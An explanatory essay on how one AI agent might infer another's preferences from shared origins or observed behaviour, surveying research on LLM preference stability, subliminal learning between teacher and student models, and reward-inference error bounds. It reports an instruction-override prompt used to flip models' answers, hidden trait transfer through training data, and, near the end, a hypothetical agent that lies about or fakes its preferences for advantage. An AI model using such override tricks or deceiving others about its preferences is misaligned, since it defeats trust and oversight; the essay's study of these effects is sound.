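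The rankings were broadly similar across the five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between any two, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog, and for none in the other three settings.

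Random variation does not explain this. In a related test, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries by traits such as culture and life expectancy. Changing the job significantly altered its choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the randomness of its output did so in 8 of 150.

These results are compatible with much of Mazeika and colleagues' finding, since the models could still agree on the broad order of outcomes. But they are strong evidence against a model having fixed exchange rates, and w is an exchange rate. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, a distinction that matters if the observer wants to help the model. For example, a model that writes a Reddit post may simply choose what it thinks a Reddit user would choose.

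Two copies of one model can therefore have different preferences as soon as they have different jobs, even if their parameters are identical. A copy can partly correct for this by taking on the other's job description before consulting its own preferences. Some shifts were also common to all five models, which ranked countries of the Global South higher than they did on average when writing for a video blog, and lower when given the bare question.

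How much correction is necessary depends on the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long term changed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), larger models gave more stable answers than smaller ones when choosing between a fixed payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. But the smallest of Trhlik and colleagues' five models, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive to a change of job, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive.

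### The same base with different training

Copies with identical parameters are the simplest case. More often, two developers start from the same base model and train it further in different ways. Two experiments appear to have opposite results on how similar the models remain after this training.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instructions and answers that had turned each into an assistant. They trained each base model on both sets, using three random seeds for every combination, and scored each resulting model on all 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar scores than models with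 the same instruction data, and the seeds made only a small difference. A comparison of versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B supported the result.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained eleven versions of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. The versions differed only in how many of the training answers matched the Democratic majority, from none to all in steps of 10%. After training, the Democratic share of the answers that matched either party's majority ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the versions, so models with the same earlier training ended up at opposite extremes.

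The difference probably comes from what the later training targeted. Itzhak and colleagues used general instruction data that wasn't designed to change the biases they measured, whereas Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same opinions they later tested. A common base is therefore good evidence about tendencies that later training has left alone, but poor evidence about those it has targeted. This is a problem for A, which can rely on B having the same driving habits but not the same battery weight, since that is exactly what an owner would adjust.

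Small differences in training can also lead to larger differences in preferences. On questions that the training had covered, Liu and colleagues' models usually leaned further to one side than their training data did. This effect was strongest after plain imitation of example answers or when the last stage taught the model to prefer one answer to another. It was weaker when the last stage rewarded answers that the model had sampled itself.

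Two models with the same measured preferences may differ in how easily those preferences can be overridden. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and told them to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 14% of the relevant questions, compared with 39% for models that had been neutral after the first stage. If A and B agree now but came to agree in different ways, the same outside pressure may make them disagree.

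A shared product name is even weaker evidence of shared preferences than a shared base. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o existed in three dated versions, and that the default could change with each release. It also cites an earlier finding that the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. This was a difference in ability, not preferences, but an observer who knew only the product name could not have predicted it.

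### Whether a model predicts itself best

A can learn about B either by running its own network or by watching B. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) came close to comparing these methods directly in *Looking Inward*, where they asked language models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might have to say, without reasoning aloud, what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth.

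Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o were each trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested on sets of prompts that neither had seen in training. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour, with 49.4% accuracy against Llama's 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

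Here the source and the target are the same model, so the gap is closer to the most a common origin can provide than to a typical case. The advantage may also fade quickly with further training. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is evidence of self-knowledge, since the extra training contained no questions about the model itself. It also means that an updated model is a worse guide to a copy that has not been updated.

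The advantage models had in predicting their own behavior was confined to short answers. No model could predict the mood of a film review it would write any better than by guessing the most common mood. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which had learned from examples of Llama's behavior, did just as well at 76.5%, perhaps because the tendency is simple enough to learn that way.

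*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to calling this introspection. If two models had different training data or learn in different ways, one may predict itself better merely because the other is unlike it. This is a serious objection to the claim that models introspect, but it doesn't weaken the case for using one model to infer a similar model's preferences, which requires only that the two be alike. However, the experiment compared whole models, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain between two versions of the same base model trained by different owners.

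### Preferences that pass between related models

Models with a common base can also become more alike after they separate. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on them. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

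Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the starting weights. If teacher and student begin with the same parameters, each parameter has the same role in both, so training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern for a skill, counting letters. A student with the same base as its teacher gained up to 32.5 percentage points, while one with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

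In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small Pythia models, which come in versions that share their starting weights, the order of their training data, both or neither. They measured how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and how much the animal's probability rose.

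| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So shared starting weights are not necessary, though they helped a great deal in these models. The order was different among OLMo models, where students that shared only the training text with their teacher did slightly better (48%) than those that shared only the starting weights (37%). In both families, transfer was by far strongest between identical models.

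The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen2.5-7B only when they trained a small add-on to the network, a method called LoRA, rather than the whole network. Tang and colleagues did get transfer from training a whole network, but in a far smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the student had to see the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions from its training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

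None of this shows that models with a common base start with the same preferences. The experiment needs a teacher that loves cats and a copy of it that does not, and a single sentence of instructions can produce this difference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the teachers in such studies always favour the thing in question. A student that talks about owls may therefore have acquired a liking for them, or only a tendency to mention them.

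Preferences can also pass between unrelated models when the training data is richer than numbers. Liu and colleagues had their politically slanted Llama models answer ordinary task questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every combination, students whose teachers had opposite leanings differed from each other in the same direction as their teachers did. An observer should therefore ask which systems have learned from one another's output as well as which ones came from the same developer. If B's owner had trained it on A's trip logs, that would be better evidence that A and B are alike than their coming from the same factory.

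### Agents that take after their owners

Everyday use can make systems of the same origin behave differently, even if no one retrains them. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people only watch. The agents run on the same open-source framework, OpenClaw, which lets an agent keep a record of its conversations with its owner and read the owner's files. Most are publicly linked to their owner's Twitter account, so the researchers could compare 10,659 agents with their owners.

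Researchers measured 43 features of what each agent and its owner wrote, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and style. On 37 of them, agents tended to score high when their owners did. The resemblance remained among agents without a public description, which suggests that owners had not simply written it into the profile. At least 32 of the 37 correlations stayed significant when the researchers excluded the agents most likely to be people posing as agents, up to a fifth of the total.

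But the correlations were weak. Their median size across all 43 features was 0.067, so an owner's rank on a typical feature accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the agents' ranks. The median for features concerned with values was 0.043. The true links may be stronger, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner. They also studied writing rather than choices, and didn't compare agents on the same model with each other, only with their owners. The study makes it plausible that use alone creates differences between copies, but gives no sign that those differences were large in the network's first week.

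### The false consensus effect

People also use themselves as a guide to others, and psychologists long regarded this as an error. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large advertising board, then asked how many of their fellow students would agree. Students who agreed estimated roughly three in five, while those who refused estimated about a third. Both groups were estimating the same number, so they could not both be right, and each had erred towards its own choice.

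Dawes (1989), in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect*, replied that a difference of this kind need not be irrational. Suppose that A knows nothing about which route other robots take. Let p be the share that take the ramp, and let every value of p from 0 to 1 be equally likely, so that the expected share is 1/2. A then observes one robot, itself, taking the ramp. By Bayes' rule, each value of p becomes more likely in proportion to p, which gives it a density of 2p. The new expected share is

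∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

A robot that took the aisle would arrive at 1/3 by the same reasoning. The two would disagree by 33 percentage points, slightly more than the students did, even though neither had made a mistake. Hoch (1987) had already found in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* that many people would have predicted others' attitudes more accurately if they had relied more on their own.

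Under this argument, A's own choice counts as one observation. If A took the ramp and has also seen ten other robots take the ramp and ten take the aisle, its own choice raises the expected share taking the ramp only from 50% to 12/23, or about 52%. A robot that took the aisle would estimate 48%. The students had known their fellow students for some time, so a difference of nearly 30 points may still have been larger than the argument justifies.

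Dawes's calculation also treats A as a random member of the group whose preferences it is estimating. That is reasonable if A knows only that B belongs to the same fleet. If A learns that B's owner has few chargers while its own owner has plenty, the relevant group becomes robots whose owners have few chargers. A is not in that group, so its own choice is no longer an observation from it.

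## What a wrong assumption costs and how to guard against it

If A has no information that B's owner has few chargers, it may keep treating B as a copy of itself. The harm from that mistake depends on how B differs from A, and on whether A only predicts B's behavior or also acts for B. The table lists six kinds of mismatch. In every row, A assumes that B shares its reward function, with w = 2, and predicts that B will take the ramp.

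| Mismatch | How B differs from A | B's score for the ramp | B's score for the aisle | B's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | B has w = 6 | −7 | −5 | Aisle |
| Missing feature | B also loses 3 points for noise on the ramp, which runs past an office | −2 | −1 | Aisle |
| Opposite sign | B is on a battery test and gains 2 points for each unit it drains | 9 | 3 | Ramp |
| Incomparable scale | All of B's rewards are ten times A's | 10 | −10 | Ramp |
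| Different belief | B has A's rewards, but its old map shows the ramp as closed | 1 | −1 | Aisle |
| Change after copying | B had w = 2 when A adopted its model of B, but its owner has since raised w to 6 | −7 | −5 | Aisle |

A wrong weight is the easiest error to repair, because A only has to change one number. A missing feature is harder to repair. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, reports that researchers usually write another driver's reward as a weighted sum of features, and such a model has no weight to adjust for a feature its designers left out. A would instead explain B's detour by setting w above 4, and would be wrong again on Sunday, when the office is empty and B would take the ramp.

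### Mistaking a belief for a preference

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. An observer that assumed they understood the game's physics might conclude that they didn't mind crashing.

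The researchers instead looked for the physics under which the players' moves would have been nearly optimal, and found a game slower than the real one. Their program then worked out from each key press where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the thrusters that would take it there. With this help, players were significantly more likely to land successfully, and they crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

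To separate beliefs from goals, Reddy and colleagues had to know the goals of the players they learned from, because they found that learning the beliefs was usually too difficult otherwise. A could try the same with trips whose purpose it knows, such as B's return to its charger, but it would still need to know how B weighs time against battery on those trips.

An agent's limited ability to plan can also mislead an observer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues describe an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, so it heads for a nearby reward without noticing one farther away. An observer that assumes the agent plans further ahead will infer that the agent values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one, or more. In the paper's tests, a wrong assumption about how the agent chose harmed the observer's inferences far more than the agent's irrationality itself did.

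It is less clear how accurate an observer's model of behaviour has to be. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that even a slight error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove that a tiny error can ruin the inferred reward, but they regard the cases where this happens as contrived and offer a condition that rules them out. Roughly, if an action starts to become less likely as the reward for something rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. Under a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed behaviour and the real behaviour.

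Hong and colleagues also tested this on Lunar Lander, with a policy copied from ten people's play. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as they moved the assumed behaviour closer to that policy. This is encouraging, but they assume that only one reward function fits the observations, which isn't true of B's trips.

### Wrong predictions and wrong help

In two rows of the table, A predicts B's route correctly despite the mismatch. During the battery test, A could predict every trip correctly and still harm B by pushing it up the ramp to save its battery. B would miss the 4 points it gains from draining 2 units, and the more weight A gave to B's interests, the more often A would push it up the ramp.

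The mismatch in scale doesn't affect the prediction either. It matters when A has to compare the robots' losses, for example if the ramp goes to whichever robot would lose more by going round. A would lose 2 of its own points and B would lose 20 of its own, but A can't tell from B's behaviour whether 20 of B's points matter more than 2 of A's.

A can also make a wrong prediction and still know how to help. If B takes the aisle because its map is old, A is still right about what B wants, and telling B that the ramp is open would gain it 2 points. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. A program that imitates an expert can use any reward function that improves the imitation, but a program meant to find out what the expert wants needs one that matches the expert's real preferences.

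Wrong predictions are also easier to discover than wrong choices made for B. If A expects B on the ramp and B appears in the aisle, A can revise its estimate. But if A chooses the route, B's trip is no longer evidence of what B prefers. If B's w is 6, A could send it up the ramp every day for a year, leaving it 2 points worse off each trip, and the records would show only trips up the ramp. Another robot that learned from those records would probably conclude that B's w was below 4.

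### Two systems that misread each other

When two systems are wrong about each other, each can behave in a way that strengthens the other's mistake. Suppose two fair robots meet every day at a doorway that only one can use at a time. A fair robot pushes in 20% of the time if it expects the other to wait, and 90% of the time if it expects the other to push in. A pushy robot pushes in 90% of the time whatever it expects. Each of the two starts out 60% sure that the other is pushy, so both usually push in.

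A knows that it is fair and assumes that B knows this too. When B pushes in, A reasons that a fair B would have expected A to wait, and so would have pushed in only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate of the probability that B is pushy rises from 60% to 87%, and to 97% after B pushes in again. B reasons about A in the same way, so each becomes more confident that the other is pushy, even though both are fair.

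If A realised that B expected it to push in, A would see that even a fair B would push in 90% of the time, so its estimate that B is pushy would stay at 60%. The error would stop growing, but one robot would have to behave differently to correct it. If A waited once, B's estimate that A is pushy would fall from 60% to about 16%, and B would usually wait the next time.

Experiments to learn another driver's preferences take time and can be risky. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a robot car that spends time on exploratory actions to learn how altruistic another driver is. The paper warns that mistaken beliefs could lead to an accident, or to a stalemate in which each vehicle believes the other is in the wrong.

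### Two cars at an intersection

In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that the other party already knows one's preferences. They simulated two cars approaching an intersection without signals, each at 18 metres per second. The cars lost points for braking, accelerating or colliding. An *aggressive* car counted only real collisions, while a *non-aggressive* one also counted close passes as collisions. Neither car knew the other's type.

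A *non-empathetic* car assumed that the other car already knew its type, and estimated only the other car's type. An *empathetic* car kept a probability for every combination of the two cars' types and allowed for the other car being wrong about it. "Empathy" here affected only how a car interpreted what it saw. It did not mean kindness, since neither kind of car gave any weight to the other car's reward.

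In the most dangerous case, both cars were aggressive, but both started with an 80% probability that any given car was non-aggressive. Each non-empathetic car therefore planned for a cautious partner that had correctly identified it as aggressive. Across the starting positions, pairs of empathetic cars had fewer collisions and higher total rewards than pairs of non-empathetic cars. The empathetic cars tended to identify the right combination of types when they were behind the other car, while the non-empathetic cars never did. The researchers suspect that the leading car's actions are more informative, because if the leading car accelerates less, it probably puts little weight on avoiding close passes.

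Empathy also helped when both cars were non-aggressive but believed that everyone was aggressive. When the initial beliefs were correct, empathy made little difference and did no harm. Correct beliefs also improved the outcome by themselves, so empathy mainly protects against a wrong starting assumption.

In the abstract of the published paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues call empathy necessary for avoiding collisions when beliefs are wrong, which is more than this evidence supports. They tested only whether empathy does better from some set of starting positions. They studied one kind of intersection, with two possible levels of aggression and both cars always of the same type. The neural networks that supplied the cars' values also had average relative errors of about 12% to 16%. In practice, when B behaves unexpectedly, A should consider whether B has misjudged A before changing its estimate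 of B's preferences.

### A limit on the loss

If A chooses for B, there is a standard limit on how much B can lose. Suppose the reward A assumes for B is never wrong by more than *e* points, whatever the state and action. If B follows the best policy under the assumed reward, its total discounted reward will fall short of the best possible by at most

2e / (1 − γ)

The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove a more general result, which reduces to this one when only the rewards are wrong. An error of e per step adds up to at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ) over the whole future. A can overrate the policy it chooses by that amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so the bound is twice that, 2e/(1 − γ).

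The loss can reach this limit. Suppose B repeatedly faces a choice between an option worth 1 point and one worth nothing, and A estimates that both are worth 0.5, so e is 0.5. If A breaks the tie the wrong way, B loses 1 point at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted losses add up to 10 points, which is exactly the limit. With γ = 0.99, they add up to 100 points.

The limit assumes that A knows the effects of B's actions and how much B discounts the future. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a term for a wrong discount factor. If the true discount factor γ is 0.9 and A uses 0.8, their limit allows a loss of five times the largest reward possible in a single step, even if A knows every reward exactly. Errors about the effects of actions can be worse, because one version of the limit in *Model approximation* multiplies them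 by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9.

The error e also has to be the largest error in any situation, including ones B rarely meets. Hong and colleagues warn that a new environment can amplify small disagreements between an inferred reward and the true one. For example, A may be badly wrong about how B values waiting for a lift. This hardly matters in a building where B takes the lift once a month, but it would matter a great deal in a tower where B takes it often.

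At the junction, the limit is much larger than the actual loss. If B has w = 6, A's score is wrong by 8 points for the ramp and by 4 for the aisle. Treating the trip as a single decision, with γ = 0, gives a limit of 2 × 8 = 16, but B loses only 2 by taking the ramp. Much of A's error raises both scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting 6 from both of A's scores gives −5 for the ramp and −7 for the aisle. Each is then wrong by 2, and the limit falls to 4. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024) similarly uses shifts and changes of scale to get tighter limits.

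A can also subtract its own margin from this bound. It prefers the ramp by 2 points, so B can lose at most 4 − 2 = 2 points, which is what B does lose. If A's margin were larger than 2e, its choice would have to be right. This is why *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (2016) argues for measuring how much a policy loses instead of how far a value function is from the true one.

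The formula does not give the value of e, and A cannot work it out from B's choices, because many reward functions explain them equally well. A therefore needs a limit on e from another source. If the factory lets owners set w only between 0 and 8, and no route drains more than 2 units, A's score for a route can be wrong by at most 6 × 2 = 12 points, provided that nothing else differs.

### Testing the borrowed model

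A can fit its model to some of B's trips and check how well the model predicts the rest. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu did this in simulated grid worlds to choose a discount factor. For each of 20 candidate discount factors, they fitted a reward function to 80% of an expert's moves, then kept the factor that gave the fewest mistakes on the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as the best that the observations allowed.

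But the discount factors that worked best were lower than the true one, 0.99. A model that looks less far ahead can produce fewer different policies, so it is less likely to fit accidents in a small set of observations. Models that were wrong about the expert's discounting therefore predicted the expert's moves better, and the test favoured them. Choosing a model this way is useful for predicting B, but a good test result is weak evidence about what B wants.

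If A tests only ordinary trips through the junction, w = 2 and w = 3.5 will predict them equally well. Trips on unfamiliar routes are more informative, and recent trips are better for detecting a change in B's settings. A also needs enough trips, since a model that is right only 80% of the time will still predict ten out of ten correctly about 11% of the time.

A should compare the accuracy of its borrowed model with that of a model that borrows nothing. If B has taken the ramp on 90 of its last 100 trips, a program that always predicts the ramp would have been right on 90% of them. If A's model does no better, its success is no evidence that B shares A's values. Kuhn and colleagues' test of a copied value function lacked this kind of comparison. The comparison is fair only if both models are trained on the same small number of B's trips, because borrowing is meant to help when there is little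 data on B. The comparison also can't test the borrowed model in places B has never been, where A needs it most.

### Leaving room for surprises

A wider prior lets A change its mind sooner. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a simple version in their intersection. Before each update, the cars mixed a little of their original belief back into their current one:

new belief = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × original belief

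Suppose A originally gave w = 6 a probability of 20%, with w = 2 as the only alternative, and uses ε = 0.05. The probability of w = 6 will then not fall below 0.05 × 20% = 1%, however often B takes the ramp. This helps A adapt if B's owner changes w. Suppose again that robots choose the ramp over the aisle with odds of e^(4−w) to 1, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Each trip along the aisle then multiplies the odds on w = 6 by about 7.4. If a long run of ramp trips had reduced those odds to one in a million, A would need seven aisle trips before it assigned w = 6 a higher probability than w = 2, compared with three under the mixing rule.

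The drawback is that A can never become more than 99% sure that w = 2, even if B never changes. The rule also keeps open only possibilities that were in A's original belief, so it would not help A discover that B dislikes noise. Reliability weighting, which uses a default prediction until the evidence clearly favors one possibility, has the same limitation.

Another precaution is to project only the rewards that A and B are likely to share, such as those for avoiding physical harm, as Bussmann and colleagues suggest for Empathic DQN. This would keep A from pushing B off the ramp, but it wouldn't help A infer which route B prefers. B may not even share A's aversion to damage. If B is a test model whose owner wants to find out what breaks it, protecting B would spoil the test.

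### Choosing an action that is acceptable either way

A can also look for an action that would be acceptable under every reward function it considers plausible. Often the best option is to leave both routes free and let B choose. But suppose A has to book B's route in advance and B must follow it. B has either w = 2 or w = 6. A third route takes 7 steps and drains 1.5 units.

| Route | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 6 | Largest loss compared with B's best route |
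|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1 | −7 | 2 |
| Aisle | −1 | −5 | 2 |
| Third route | 0 | −6 | 1 |

The third route is never B's favourite, but B cannot lose more than 1 point by taking it. It can still lose B more on average than acting on A's best guess. If A is 90% sure that B has w = 2, booking the ramp loses B 0.2 points on average, while the third route always loses it 1. This kind of caution makes most sense when A cannot put a probability on B's preferences, or when a large loss would be much worse than several small ones.

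The result also depends on which reward functions A considers. If A leaves out the true one, the route it rates as safe may be bad. If A includes every conceivable reward function, it may find no acceptable route.

### When asking is worth the cost

A could instead ask B for its w before booking. Suppose that only the ramp and the aisle are available, that B has w = 2 with probability *p* and w = 6 otherwise, and that asking costs 0.5 points in time and battery. The wrong route costs B 2 points in either case. Without asking, A should book the ramp if p is above one half and the aisle if it is below. Its expected loss is then

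2 × (the smaller of p and 1 − p)

If B answers truthfully, A always books the right route and loses only 0.5 points for asking. Asking therefore improves A's score on average when p is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Probability that w = 2 | Best guess | Expected loss from guessing | Loss from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Aisle | 0.2 | 0.5 | Guess |
| 0.25 | Aisle | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
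| 0.5 | Either route | 1 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.75 | Ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | Ramp | 0.2 | 0.5 | Guess |

Asking is worthwhile over a wider range of p if mistakes lose more points. If the wrong route lost B 10 points, asking would be worthwhile for any p between 0.05 and 0.95. The range also widens if A can reuse the answer. Over ten trips with the original penalty, one question deducts only 0.05 points per trip, so asking is worthwhile when p is between 0.025 and 0.975, assuming B's owner doesn't change w in the meantime.

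A may also be wrong about p. Suppose it thinks that 90% of robots like B have w = 2, but the real figure is 60%. A will book the ramp without asking and lose 0.8 points on average, when asking would have lost it 0.5. Overconfidence is harmful because it stops A from asking the question that could correct it. The calculation also counts B's loss and the penalty for asking in the same points, so if their scales don't match, A can make the wrong choice about whether to ask.

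### Answers that may be false

The range from 0.25 to 0.75 assumes that B answers truthfully and knows its own w. If B's answers are right only 90% of the time, following them loses an average of 0.2 points, in addition to the 0.5 points lost by asking. Asking is then worthwhile only when p is between 0.35 and 0.65. If B's answers are right 75% of the time, asking is never worthwhile.

When A is booking a route purely for B's benefit, B has no reason to lie, because a false answer would only get it a worse route. But in the loading hall, B can get the ramp by exaggerating how much it would lose by going round. If a robot with w = 2 and a robot with w = 3 would both claim w = 0, A can't tell from the answer which one it is dealing with.

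A different rule can remove the reason to lie. In a *second-price auction*, the robot that claims the larger loss gets the ramp but pays the amount the other robot claimed. Suppose A would lose 2 points by going round and B, with w = 3, would lose 1. If B claims a loss of 4, it wins the ramp and saves 1 point but has to pay 2, so it would do better to tell the truth and go round. The rule needs someone to collect the payments, and the payments have to count in both robots' rewards. If they don't count in B's, B can still exaggerate without losing anything.

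If A ignores B's answers and relies on its behaviour, B can fake that too. A robot with w = 6 can pretend to have w = 2 by taking the ramp while A is watching, though it loses 2 points per trip. This is worthwhile if B gains more than that from the false impression, for example because A gives up better charging times. The risk is greatest when A cares about B's interests and B doesn't care about A's. A should give more weight to choices that B would have lost many points by faking, and to trips B made before it had anything to gain from A's opinion of it.
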